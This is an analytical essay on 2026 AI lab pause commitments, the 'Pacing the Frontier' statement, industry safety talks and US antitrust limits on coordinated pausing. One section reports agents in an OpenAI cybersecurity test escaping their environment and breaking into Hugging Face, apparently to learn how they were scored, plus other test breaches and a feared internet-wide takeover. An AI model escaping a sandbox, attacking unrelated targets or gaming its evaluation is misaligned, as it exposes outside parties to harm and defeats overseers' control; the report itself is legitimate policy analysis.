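Anthropic gave several reasons. It had hoped that a model clearly crossing a threshold could persuade other companies and governments to act, but its tests often couldn't show whether a model had crossed one. Governments had moved slowly. One company might be unable to build some of the later safeguards, such as security that could stop the most capable state hackers. The main reason was the collective action problem. If Anthropic stopped while less careful developers continued, those developers would set the pace, and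 Anthropic would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, told TIME that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", Futurism reported.

According to Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), version 3.4, the company had not yet faced this situation, but it looked likely enough to prepare for. Anthropic had taken its promise seriously enough to build costly safeguards, yet it withdrew the most demanding part of that promise before it came due because it expected its rivals not to match it.

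In the new policy, Anthropic still promises to delay "highly capable" models, meaning models that could replace all of its researchers and engineers at a competitive cost, or that have helped to double the pace of AI progress. Anthropic will delay such a model until it can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained, provided it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one too. It will also delay if it can't yet make that case but has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can.

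Neither promise covers a close race in which at least one competitor is careless or secretive. That is the most likely situation, given how often the leading labs overtake each other. Anthropic has said since April that it remains free to pause whenever it thinks it should, but it could do that without a policy.

Williams and Freund point out that Anthropic's default has also changed. Under the old policy, Anthropic started with strict requirements and could relax them if rivals were lax. Under the new one, it starts with looser requirements and tightens them if rivals are strict or if it has a clear lead. The two policies might lead to similar behaviour if labs had perfect information. But labs can't see much of what their rivals do, so it matters a great deal that the default is now to continue.

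Holden Karnofsky, who led the policy's rewrite, accepts in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Anthropic was responsible for the impression that it had committed to pausing alone. He also thought the old policy created a bad incentive, because declaring that a model had crossed a threshold could trigger a very expensive response. The change at first alarmed Williams and Freund, but they came to see it as better than keeping a promise the company wouldn't follow. They had already thought Anthropic was unlikely to pause. They still see a loss, because a pause would have been a costly and therefore believable signal of danger. A published report admitting unacceptable risk would not get the same reaction if the company carried on.

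The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz is harsher in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. He credits Anthropic with announcing the change in advance, but argues that the company broke promises people had relied on, and that this makes later coordination harder, both between labs and with governments. A rival deciding whether to believe Anthropic's next promise now has to allow for another revision. The rival also knows that Anthropic tends to publish its revisions, which it couldn't expect of a lab that quietly ignored its own policy.

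### "We will if you will"

By then, campaigners had begun asking for conditional commitments, which were easier to give. In September 2025, Michaël Trazzi, a former AI safety researcher, went on hunger strike outside Google DeepMind's London office. He wanted Hassabis to commit publicly to halting the development of new frontier models if the other major AI companies agreed to do the same. Hassabis made no such commitment at the time. Guido Reichstadter, who was fasting outside Anthropic's San Francisco office, demanded that Anthropic stop outright.

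Four months later, at the World Economic Forum in Davos, Hassabis came close to this when he spoke of advocating a pause if every competitor joined in, but he committed neither DeepMind nor Google. Amodei, appearing with him, said geopolitical rivals made it hard to slow down. If the United States stopped selling chips to China, he said, the race would be between himself and Hassabis, and he was confident the two of them could work it out. Five weeks later Anthropic dropped its promise to pause. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* noted that both men had recently suggested no company could slow down without regulators.

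Anthropic made a conditional commitment on 4 June 2026, in an essay by Marina Favaro and Jack Clark. It expects that it would slow down or temporarily pause if other developers at or near the frontier verifiably did so too. Verification systems would have to cover developers around the world and prevent a bad actor from using the slowdown to get ahead in secret.

The essay adds that a meaningful pause would need several well-resourced labs, in more than one country, to stop under the same conditions. Anthropic promised to research the missing systems and organise talks with policymakers, researchers and other companies.

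This is more specific than anything Hassabis said, and it came from the company rather than from one executive. But "expect" is a weak word, and the condition can't be met until somebody builds the means of verification, so the promise required nothing of Anthropic on the day it was made. Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026) questioned the timing, since Anthropic had reportedly filed for a stock market listing a few days earlier. Amodei has since made the promise harder to interpret. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", though he says Anthropic would stop if it came to think AI couldn't be built safely. The two statements are compatible if he doubts the conditions will ever be met, but in that case the promise has little value.

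OpenAI took a different position in the same week. On 3 June, it argued in *A blueprint for democratic governance of frontier AI* (2026) that democratic governments should decide the pace of AI, rather than any single lab, company or interest group, as MLex (2026) reported. Five days later, in *Built for broad benefit*, Altman and Pachocki (2026) called for an international organisation that could, among other things, slow frontier development when needed. They did not say what OpenAI would do before such a body existed, and they listed building an automated AI researcher as one of the company's three main goals.

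Anthropic and OpenAI both want governments involved, and both think that one lab can't do much alone. Anthropic told its rivals what it would do if they stopped. OpenAI said who ought to decide on a pause, but not whether it would match a rival's.

Later that month, Amodei, Altman and Hassabis attended a lunch with heads of government at the G7 summit in France. All three called for international cooperation, but the meeting produced no binding commitments, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic and Google DeepMind called for a US-led AI coalition*. By midsummer each had published a plan for regulation. As Axios summarised them, Amodei wanted a federal agency like the American aviation regulator, with the power to block a model's release. Hassabis preferred a body funded by industry and overseen by government, whose reviews would be voluntary at first. Altman wanted an international forum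 modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency.

The Internet Governance Project, a research group at Georgia Tech, doubted that Anthropic's research on verification would solve the main problem. The group had once tried to help create a neutral international organisation for identifying who was behind cyberattacks. It found that people knew well enough what such a body should do, but rival states would not commit to it.

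### "Pacing the Frontier"

On 28 July 2026, employees of several frontier labs published a joint statement, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). It asks only that the US government back an international effort to build "the technical and governance tools needed to deliberately pace the frontier" of automated AI development. It does not ask any lab to act. The statement had 1,171 signatories in an early count and more than 1,200 by the next day. The nonprofits Guidelight AI Standards and Encode AI helped to organise it.

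The signatories include Amodei and Kaplan from Anthropic, OpenAI's chief scientist and chief research officer, Meta AI's chief scientist and Google DeepMind's chief strategy officer. No earlier appeal had so many senior signatories from competing labs. However, they signed as individuals, and the comments they added carry a note that the views expressed don't necessarily represent those of any company.

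The signatories disagreed considerably in those comments. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote that the world is in a deadly race, that nobody is willing to stop unilaterally, and that people must coordinate to slow down. Danny Sawyer of Google thinks deliberate pacing would be extremely difficult and could do more harm than good, according to The Decoder. He signed because he thinks a planned approach would be better than a panicked response to a crisis. Joshua Achiam of OpenAI didn't know what form the tools should take and hoped they wouldn't become excessive. Peter Wildeford, head of policy at the AI Policy Network, had talked to many signatories and told Fortune that they wanted only the option of a pause, not a pause itself.

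John Schulman, the chief scientist of Thinking Machines, wanted labs to start designing coordination mechanisms voluntarily before the government got involved, although the statement he was signing leaves the first step to the US government. The labs could have started that week. Designing a mechanism doesn't commit anyone to using it, so the fear of falling behind is a poor reason not to start.

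The 2026 statement probably drew broad support partly because it asks for little. The 2023 letter, which few lab leaders signed, asked labs to stop immediately. The 2026 statement asks a government to help prepare for a decision that someone might make later. Its signatures are good evidence that worry had spread to lab leaders, but much weaker evidence that the labs would accept a slowdown.

### Why the promises do not add up to an agreement

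Suppose labs A and B each promise to pause if the other verifiably pauses. Both keep their promises if they both pause, but also if they both race indefinitely, because neither has promised to go first. A lab breaks its promise only if it keeps going after verifying that the other has paused.

The problem gets worse with more labs. If every lab promises to pause once all the others have, no lab is obliged to pause until all but one have stopped. With the seven American and four Chinese developers counted earlier, ten would have to stop before the eleventh was obliged to.

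Labs could get around this by making their promises depend on other labs' signatures instead of their conduct. Each lab could sign a text under which all of them stop on a set date if enough have signed by then. Many treaties similarly take effect once a set number of states have ratified them. A lab could sign early without putting itself at a disadvantage. None of the 2026 statements took this form.

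The conditions also cover different labs. Anthropic's applies to developers "at or near the frontier", while Hassabis spoke of every competitor. If Anthropic, OpenAI and Google stopped and Moonshot didn't, Hassabis's condition would not be met. Anthropic's might be, depending on whether a lab several months behind counts as near the frontier. OpenAI's position sets no condition that another lab could meet.

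Nobody is responsible for certifying that any condition has been met, either. Even with full access to its own models, Anthropic struggled to tell whether they had crossed its thresholds. It revised its threshold for automated research in April and again in July, and wrote that the threshold had proven difficult to define in practice. Checking whether a rival has stopped training may be easier than measuring what a model can do, but somebody still has to check, and the other labs have to believe the result.

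The record also can't prove that labs would break a conditional promise, because none of these conditions was ever met. Anthropic's rewrite shows that a lab may drop a promise to stop alone, but that is much harder to keep than a promise to stop together. The cases are also few and far from independent, since most involve the same three companies and often the same executives. A lab might behave differently under other leaders or after a worse accident.

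Schulman signed the statement because he thought it helped establish common knowledge about the possible need for coordination. Something is common knowledge when everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on. This can matter a lot in an assurance game. If two chief scientists each privately want a slowdown but assume that the other doesn't, both labs will race, and a public statement can easily correct that mistake.

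But it only helps with what the statement makes known. After July, each lab knew that senior people at the others wanted the option of slowing down, but not whether they would use it or on what terms. Comments like Gao's also spread the belief that nobody will stop first, which gives each lab more reason to wait.

More happened in the following months, including Amodei's September essay and Anthropic's pause on the general release of new advanced models, which Eadicicco (2026) reported on 30 November in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. The statement may have made such steps easier. But OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in the same month the statement appeared, and either the statement or the break-in could have changed people's minds.

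## What the labs' own talks produced in 2026

Between September and December 2026, the leaders of the main American labs said publicly that AI development should slow down, and three of their companies held private talks about safety. This episode is the closest thing so far to a direct test of whether rivals can restrain one another by talking. Several conditions favoured agreement. Only a few labs had to agree, their leaders said they had much the same fear, and two events had just made that fear front-page news.

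### The break-in and the resignation

In July, OpenAI was running a cybersecurity test on many agents, which are AI models that carry out long tasks without step-by-step instructions. The agents escaped the test environment and broke into Hugging Face. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, investigated and reported in August that about 700 agents had joined the attack, apparently to learn how OpenAI was scoring them.

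The break-in hurt nobody and did little economic damage. But the agents had attacked targets unrelated to their task, and Amodei wrote that they had sacrificed themselves for the group's success. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm with similar faults could take over the entire internet. He also urged every frontier company to act as if the incident had happened to it. Some of them had had similar incidents. Anthropic had disclosed that its own models breached three organisations during cybersecurity tests, and it reported a fourth breach on 9 September, according to The Business Times' *Anthropic CEO urges slower AI development as Altman, Musk rally behind call*. Meta had also disclosed a breach.

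Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned from Anthropic on 8 or 9 September. He accused both companies of "gambling with our lives" by racing towards superintelligence, and wrote that the people building AI believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Evan Hubinger, who still worked at Anthropic, replied that he and others there do worry about this. He put the chance of AI killing everyone within the next decade above 10%.

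Fifty-one days before the midterm elections, members of Congress begged the Speaker to keep the House in session and act on AI. Berkowitz (2026), in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, suggested that publicly putting safety first might be the industry's only way to avoid a crackdown on terms set by others. The lab leaders therefore had a reason to call for restraint that week, whether or not they meant it.

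### Amodei's three steps

Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier* on 12 September. His plan begins with the embedded evaluators that Anthropic promised to host. They would check whether a lab keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess both the training process and the finished models.

Amodei calls the second step democratic coordination. No lab can carry it out alone, because it is an industry-wide deal on safety standards and the rate of unchecked progress.

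Global coordination would include China and other authoritarian states. The Los Angeles Times' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* reported that Amodei ranked several possible agreements by difficulty. The easiest would ban a few obviously dangerous uses of AI, such as making biological weapons. Getting rival countries to test their models before release would be harder. A "speed limit" on recursive self-improvement, which he compared to Cold War caps on missile numbers, would be harder still, and a full pause would be hardest.

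Amodei also argued that if the democracies slowed down on their own and lost more time than their lead over China, Chinese projects would pull ahead. Because that lead is four to nine months, his argument rules out a long pause unless China joins it.

### What the other leaders endorsed

Musk, Altman and Hassabis had all replied within nine hours, and news coverage treated this as agreement. They had agreed to rather different things.

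Altman went furthest, writing that he agreed on the need to pace frontier development. He called embedded evaluators a "great idea" and said OpenAI would bring them in too. He welcomed a federal framework of safety standards, but thought OpenAI could start on safety without waiting for a law or an antitrust exemption. He wrote that progress should be "slower than it otherwise could be", though it would still be rapid and pacing did not mean stopping. He did not specify a speed or name a limit that OpenAI would share with its rivals.

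Hassabis wrote that the direction was correct and that "the details need working through". He then pointed to his own July proposal for an industry standards body, according to ETV Bharat's *Google, OpenAI And Anthropic May Launch AI Safety Body By Early 2027* (2026). He didn't promise that Google would admit evaluators. He had stepped down in August from running Google's AI work, so his support may have bound Google less than Altman's bound OpenAI.

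Musk's full reply was "Dario is right," with no promise about SpaceXAI. He later proposed that competing labs test one another's models before release, according to Fladgate's *AI Round-Up* (2026). Berkowitz (2026) pointed out in *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for slowdown in AI development* that Musk also had a commercial tie to Amodei, since Anthropic is a major customer for Musk's data-centre capacity.

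Mark Zuckerberg, who runs Meta, disagreed. He argued that labs already have strong natural incentives to move at a safe pace, and that each company should be responsible for the safety of its own products. Over the summer he had reportedly called President Trump to advise against a standards body. If Zuckerberg believes what he said, Meta's leaders see little danger in racing, and no promise from Anthropic or OpenAI would change what Meta does.

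Smaller companies had a different complaint. CNA's *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google working to create AI standards body* reported that Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian lab Cohere, objected to a handful of labs from one country setting the limits for everyone and accused them of forming a "cartel".

David Sacks doubted that the labs were sincere. He dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down on their own before any law required it, Berkowitz reported. If they didn't, Sacks wrote, their appeal would be "just another bid for regulatory capture", by which he meant rules that large companies can afford and start-ups can't.

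### The private talks

On 13 September, The Information's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Quietly Discussed an AI Safety Standards Body* reported that the three companies had been discussing a joint body even before Amodei's essay. According to Scripps News' *Top AI companies have discussed creating their own standards body*, people familiar with the talks told CNN that Hassabis's July proposal had started them and that they would continue with or without the Trump administration. Coxon's resignation came after the talks had begun, so it can't have caused them, although it probably made them more urgent.

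Chris Lehane, OpenAI's policy chief, confirmed the talks the following Tuesday, telling reporters in Washington that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had spent several weeks discussing how to coordinate on safety. Bloomberg understood this to mean cooperation on safety rather than a broader agreement to slow or halt development, according to Asianet Newsable's summary of its report. Lehane also said that the companies needed no antitrust waiver for what they were discussing. He said any voluntary standards would supplement mandatory federal safeguards, not replace them, according to dpa-AFX's *OpenAI, Anthropic And Google Discuss Joint AI Safety Standards* (2026).

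According to Business Today, Altman had hinted to Fortune that he was talking privately with other AI leaders, and he reportedly told OpenAI's staff that the companies would have to create the new body without relying on the US government to lead. None of these accounts describes a negotiation over how fast to train models. The talks left out SpaceXAI, Meta and the Chinese developers.

### A standards body without a regulator

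Hassabis had modelled his industry-funded body on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees American brokers. Independent experts would staff it and test the most capable models before release, under government supervision.

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic dropped government supervision from the plan, though they had first asked for federal oversight (Stan, 2026, *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*). The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported on 24 September that they were going ahead on their own and hoped to launch the group by the end of the year or early in 2027. Its provisional name was the Standards Authority for Frontier AI (SAFA).

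According to *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, 李's Chinese-language account of The Information's report, the White House had considered a public-private regulator and drafted an executive order. The effort stalled after Zuckerberg and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, opposed it. The White House then told Google, Anthropic and OpenAI to reach a consensus within the industry before the government did anything more.

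SAFA would have four main tasks under the plan:

- supporting outside tests of models before release;
- setting rules for how developers report safety and security incidents;
- spelling out how labs should carry out the safety promises they have already made;
- accrediting independent auditors.

The working group had not settled whether SAFA should test models itself, how it would divide that work with CAISI, or who could join. The group didn't expect SAFA to cover Meta or most open-source developers at first, though it might once their models became capable enough. The group had listed candidates for the top jobs, including Sriram Krishnan, who advised the Trump administration on AI, and Condoleezza Rice, a former secretary of state. The companies had not yet approached everyone on the list.

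None of those tasks limits how fast a lab can develop AI. A pacing agreement would need accredited auditors and a definition of frontier models, so SAFA could still lay useful groundwork for one. But the loss of a government supervisor matters. Askell and colleagues' comparison of the nuclear and chemical industries suggests that self-regulation works better when backed by a regulator with real penalties. As planned, SAFA would look more like the chemical industry's programme. 李 also quotes a person who had worked with the Frontier Model Forum, the earlier industry body, and who thought that companies and policymakers sometimes create new institutions in response to worry.

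### Twelve weeks later

By 5 December, no lab had announced a signed agreement to pace or pause AI development, and the three companies had not announced SAFA's launch, though they had done several other things.

| Subject | Situation on 5 December 2026 | Joint agreement? |
|---|---|---|
| Embedded evaluators | Anthropic and OpenAI each gave outside assessors access | No, separate promises that roughly matched |
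| Standards body | Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had a plan but no launch | Not yet |
| Measure of capability | OpenAI and Anthropic each published their own figures | No, matching disclosures |
| Limit on training | OpenAI paused in September; Anthropic delayed a training run from November | No |
| Limit on release | OpenAI cancelled a release; Anthropic held some models back | No |
| Outside auditors | Six companies accepted deadlines under the White House Accord | Yes, but voluntary and arranged by the government |

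The last row refers to commitments the labs signed at the White House on 29 September. At a meeting on 3 December, the signatories agreed to hire an external auditor by the end of the month, according to The Standard's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. The next day, executives from six companies, including Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, attended a reception at Buckingham Palace to launch the Dumfries House Principles, which they had helped King Charles draft. The National's *King Charles leads push against 'misuse' of AI technology* (2026) noted that the principles aren't meant to shape future regulation.

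A lawsuit filed in September alleges that Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google coordinated to slow AI development, according to Scripps News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026). The labs could in theory have reached such an agreement and kept it secret. However, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November, complained that the company was making important safety decisions without knowing whether other labs worked to comparable standards. It gave as an example OpenAI's own September pause in training, which it said came at "a real competitive cost". OpenAI would have had little reason to write this if it had a working secret pact, except as cover.

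The labs also kept releasing models. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 ten days after Amodei's essay, and Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November. METR reviewed Anthropic's internal data and estimated that the company was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. Progress had not visibly slowed, though it might have been faster without the September promises.

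### Why there was no joint limit

The talks produced no pause, partly because none of the leaders wanted one. Amodei and Altman both said that pacing did not mean stopping, and Lehane described talks about safety. Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026), a reprinted Axios column, reports that some staff at OpenAI and Anthropic wanted to stop training new models entirely, but nobody has reported that any company proposed this to the others. The events of autumn 2026 are therefore poor evidence about whether labs could negotiate a pause. They are better evidence about pacing, because the heads of four labs publicly endorsed it and then set no shared limit.

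Amodei says that American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart, so a lab that slowed down alone could soon fall behind. But OpenAI and Anthropic each accepted a delay alone, and a joint limit should have put each at less of a disadvantage. Competition therefore better explains why a lab would refuse to rely on a joint limit it couldn't check than why it would refuse any joint limit. In September, neither company had embedded evaluators, and they had not agreed on a measure of capability.

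Pressure from the stock market seems a weaker explanation. Anthropic listed its shares on 19 November and raised $81 billion, so it had reason to avoid alarming investors that autumn. It warned in its prospectus that safety measures could slow its progress relative to competitors, according to Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*. But OpenAI also signed nothing, even though it put off its own listing until 2027 because, Altman said, it had too much safety work to do. Investors weren't obviously hostile to restraint either. Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day it announced a delay of at least six weeks in training its next model, though index funds also had to buy the shares that day, so the rise may have had little to do with the delay.

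The labs may have been afraid of antitrust law. Amodei wanted an antitrust waiver for some kinds of coordination, the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission said he was "deeply suspicious" of such requests, and the lawsuit arrived within ten days of the essay. Lehane said that no waiver was needed, but he was talking about safety cooperation, not a joint slowdown. The labs then worked together on testing and auditing but avoided shared limits. They might have done the same if they simply didn't want a limit, so their behavior doesn't show whether the law held them back.

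White House opposition helps explain why no law passed. Trump called the warnings a hoax and attacked the labs' efforts to slow development. It is much less clear that the administration prevented a private deal, because it told the three companies to agree among themselves first. House Speaker Mike Johnson also wanted AI leaders to meet immediately and work out standards with the government, and complained that there was "no consensus among them" on what the standards should be. Still, a friendlier government could have offered legal protection for a joint limit, so the companies might have gone further under a different president.

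Disagreement about the danger explains Meta's absence, but Altman and Amodei sounded equally frightened. Altman said it was unacceptable to take something like a 10% chance of killing everybody by the end of the decade. Amodei had earlier put the chance of things going "really, really badly" at 25%. They disagreed more about the remedy. In November OpenAI proposed limits based on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. Kaplan (2026) welcomed the idea in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* but found three drawbacks to basing a limit on perplexity.

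The labs may have set no limit simply because they needed more time. Twelve weeks is very little time for a treaty, and SAFA's planned launch date had not passed. But twelve weeks is also almost half of the six months in which Amodei thought a swarm might become able to take over the internet. If SAFA opens in early 2027 and the labs still set no limit, lack of time will be a much less convincing explanation.

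Several of these causes probably contributed, and one episode can't show how much each mattered. But the most immediate obstacle seems to have been that nobody had proposed a limit precise enough to sign. The September endorsements contained no number, date or trigger. Until OpenAI published its proposal in November, even two willing labs would have had to draft terms themselves before they could negotiate.

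### Steps that one lab took and another matched

The best argument for the talks is that the labs began to copy each other's burdensome steps. Anthropic promised to host embedded evaluators, and Altman matched the promise the same day. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that METR's team had started work. Six METR employees received office space, company hardware and access broadly comparable to that of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*. They can publish their findings without Anthropic's approval, subject to limited redactions.

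OpenAI followed on 16 November by signing agreements with four outside assessors, including METR. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, was glad that it had done so voluntarily, but argued that the arrangement falls short of the employee-like access Altman had promised. OpenAI presented the agreements as a way to meet the White House Accord and didn't mention Altman's pledge. The two labs had matched each other's promises in September, but by the end of November Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thought that Anthropic wasn't fully delivering either, because both companies have intellectual property to protect.

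Sharing data went more smoothly. OpenAI published its perplexity figures going back to GPT-3.5, although this showed competitors where it stood. Pachocki hoped this would be a step towards "a shared scientific basis for future pacing efforts" (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*). On 4 December Kaplan published Anthropic's equivalent curve and said he was eager to work on shared measures.

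It's unclear how much the private talks contributed to any of this. Altman's promise on evaluators was a response to a public essay, and Kaplan's figures were a response to a public post. OpenAI had said in August, a month before the essay, that it would slow development of its Astra model because of cybersecurity concerns. The White House Accord also called for companies to use outside auditors or evaluators, so the government may have influenced OpenAI's November agreements. This evidence suggests that the labs' public actions influenced each other more than their private negotiations did.

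In models of repeated games, small matched steps can matter because they give each side evidence about the other and shorten the time in which either could cheat unnoticed. METR now has some access to both Anthropic and OpenAI, which an outside evaluator needs in order to compare them. But a lab can match another's disclosure without slowing down. Pachocki's proposal would go further by having labs adopt common limits and promise not to cross each one until they could understand and monitor their models well enough. When Kaplan replied, the two companies had not adopted any such limit together.

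## Whether competition law lets rivals agree to slow down

A common limit like the one Pachocki proposed would be an agreement between competitors about how fast to improve their products. American courts have long been hostile to such agreements, and the law has no general exception for dangerous products. But the legal risk depends heavily on what the labs agree to and who runs the arrangement.

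### What Section 1 forbids

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American law against collusion, prohibits every "contract", "combination" or "conspiracy" in restraint of trade, all of which require at least two parties. A lab that pauses alone can't violate Section 1, and neither can two labs that independently decide to slow down, even in the same week.

But courts can infer an agreement from what companies say and do, even if they signed nothing. In *Interstate Circuit v. United States* (1939), the manager of two Texas cinema chains wrote to eight film distributors asking for the same restrictions, and named all eight on every letter. Nobody proved that the distributors had spoken to one another. The Supreme Court still found a conspiracy, because each distributor went along with the request knowing that the others had received it too. Similarly, if a campaigner visits the labs one at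 a time and collects a promise from each that depends on the others, a court might find an agreement between the labs even if they had never met.

Courts judge most agreements under the rule of reason, weighing the benefits for competition against the harms. A few kinds are illegal per se, meaning that courts condemn them without asking why the companies made them. Price fixing is the best-known example, and agreements to limit output are another. *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) explains that these can include limits on developing products as well as on selling them. A joint pause is, in form, an agreement to stop developing and releasing products, so a judge could strike it down without hearing any evidence about the dangers of AI.

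The law firm Holland & Knight thinks the choice between these two approaches would decide a case about pacing. If a court saw the deal as a "naked" output limit, with no purpose except the restriction itself, it would probably find the deal illegal even if the safety reason were compelling.

Losing an antitrust case would be expensive, because customers who win collect three times their losses. State attorneys general can also sue, even if federal officials don't object to the deal. Felstead, a policy fellow at the Center for Law & AI Risk, thinks the prospect of years in court could deter labs from a pause that courts might eventually find legal.

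### The engineers who argued for safety

The main precedent against a safety defence is *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978). The society's code of ethics barred members from competitive bidding, so a client had to choose an engineer before discussing the fee. The society argued that price competition would lower the quality of engineering and endanger the public. The Supreme Court rejected this argument, calling it "nothing less than a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act".

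The Court held that Congress had already chosen competition, and that competitors can't defend an agreement by arguing that competition is bad for their particular trade. It did not decide whether cheap engineering was dangerous. Even under the rule of reason, a company has to argue that its agreement helps competition overall. This is awkward for the labs, because the engineers lost with almost the same argument that labs would most naturally make for a joint pause, which is that competition makes them neglect safety and so endangers everyone.

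Unlike the engineers' ban, which was permanent and covered simple jobs as well as complicated ones, a pause could be temporary and follow a failed safety test. Felstead thinks courts might be more sympathetic to AI labs, since the possible harm is catastrophic and would fall largely on people who had never bought anything from them. But good intentions didn't help the defendants in *FTC v. Superior Court Trial Lawyers Association* (1990). Lawyers who represented poor defendants in Washington had refused to take new cases until the city raised their fees. Better pay might well have meant better representation, but the Court still held the boycott illegal per se.

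### A pause that starts with a failed test

The most detailed plan for a joint pause dates from 2023, when Alaga and Schuett, in *Coordinated pausing*, proposed a scheme with five steps:

1. Evaluators test frontier models for dangerous capabilities, such as finding software vulnerabilities or helping someone develop biological weapons.
2. If a model fails, its developer stops training it and stops developing or deploying similar models. It also restricts access to similar models already in use and holds back related research.
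3. The other developers learn of the failure and do the same with their own similar models.
4. During the pause, the developer secures the model, investigates why it failed and adds safeguards.
5. Work resumes when the model meets a safety threshold, which may be stricter than the one that triggered the pause.

This pause would start only after a test had found something alarming and would stop only some of the labs' work, unlike the one in the Future of Life Institute's open letter. Alaga and Schuett leave open what should count as failing and how similar two models have to be. They also worry that a leading lab might trigger a pause dishonestly to hold back its rivals, or that a lagging one might do so to catch up. Competition law exists partly to prevent such abuse.

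The scheme has four versions. The last column of the table gives the legal risk of each under American law, based on Felstead's analysis.

| Version | Who enforces the pause | Who decides when it ends | Legal risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary pausing | Nobody, though the public can apply pressure | Each developer | Low |
| Pausing agreement | The developers, through contractual penalties | The developers together | High |
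| Shared auditor | An auditor with a separate contract with each developer | The auditor | Medium |
| Legal requirement | A regulator | The regulator | Very low |

Voluntary pausing carries little legal risk because each lab decides for itself. A formal agreement carries the most legal risk because the labs would be promising one another to restrict supply, which a court could treat as illegal per se.

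The shared auditor is the hardest version to judge. Alaga and Schuett consider it a particularly promising compromise between what would help society and what labs might accept. They expect that using a third party could ease the antitrust problem, though they say they are not experts in this area of law. Felstead agrees that this version is easier to defend than a direct agreement. But one company's failed test would still stop another's product, so the contracts would work much like a deal between the labs. *Interstate Circuit* supports this worry, because each lab would sign with the auditor knowing that its rivals had accepted the same terms.

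### Why an effective pause is easier to attack

To win under Section 1, a plaintiff has to show that an agreement exists and what its terms are. Felstead's central point is that the features that make a pause work also provide this proof. Labs need a firm commitment, a duty to notify one another, verification and some consequence for defection, and a contract setting out these terms would be the plaintiff's best evidence.

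Competition law is therefore a much greater threat to private deals that might hold than to vague endorsements, which are unlikely to slow anyone down.

Alaga and Schuett suggest several ways to reduce the legal risk, but most of them would weaken the pause. Labs could each commit without discussing it first. They could avoid mentioning whether they plan to pause when they warn others about a dangerous capability, and avoid retaliating against labs that don't take part. But labs in an assurance game need to know each other's intentions, and labs that follow this advice can't share them.

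Conditional commitments raise the same difficulty. Anthropic's commitment is fairly safe legally because no rival has accepted it. A document that takes effect once enough labs sign would bind them better, but it would be one of the worst options legally because the signatures would prove that the labs had agreed.

### Arguments that might succeed

A lab's lawyers could more easily defend a delay that was part of a larger joint project than a bare agreement to slow down. Courts usually apply the rule of reason to an ancillary restraint, a restriction that companies reasonably need to do something legitimate together. For example, someone who buys a bakery can require the seller not to open another one across the street. Similarly, two labs that tested each other's unreleased models might agree to hold each model back until the tests were complete. They would have to show that the testing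 was genuine and that it required the delay.

*NCAA v. Board of Regents* (1984) also leaves some room for argument. The Supreme Court wrote that courts ordinarily condemn output limits per se, but it didn't apply the per se rule to college football, because teams can't play at all unless they agree on some rules. It still struck down the limit on televised games. A lab could argue that nobody can sell very powerful AI responsibly without common rules. That would be a decent argument for a shared safety standard, but a weaker one for a shared limit on the pace of development.

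Exchanging safety information is less risky than agreeing on limits. David Lawrence, an antitrust lawyer, told Lawfare that some information sharing falls under the rule of reason and isn't as bad as price fixing, though it can still be a problem. The Mercatus Center, a generally pro-market research centre at George Mason University, has asked the federal agencies to confirm that they would ordinarily judge joint standards and safety testing under the rule of reason.

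A European case shows roughly where the limits of technical cooperation lie. In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW a total of €875 million for colluding with Daimler over diesel exhaust systems, which inject a fluid called AdBlue to remove nitrogen oxides. Daimler avoided a fine by reporting the cartel. The companies had agreed on the size of the AdBlue tanks and how far a car could travel between refills, and so avoided competing to clean exhaust better than the law required. They had not fixed prices, and this was the Commission's first cartel decision based only on a limit to technical development.

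A regulator might well see the labs' motives more favourably than the carmakers', because the carmakers were holding back a technology that protects people, while the labs would be holding back one they consider dangerous. But the Commission's decision shows that an agreement about technical progress can be a cartel even when it does not fix prices, and the American labs all sell in Europe. The decision also shows how a common safety standard could backfire if labs treated it as an upper limit and stopped trying to be safer than their rivals.

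The Commission did not object to some of the carmakers' joint work, including a standard filler neck for the AdBlue tank and shared dosing software. AI labs could probably agree on test methods and incident reports in the same way.

### Do the labs need a waiver?

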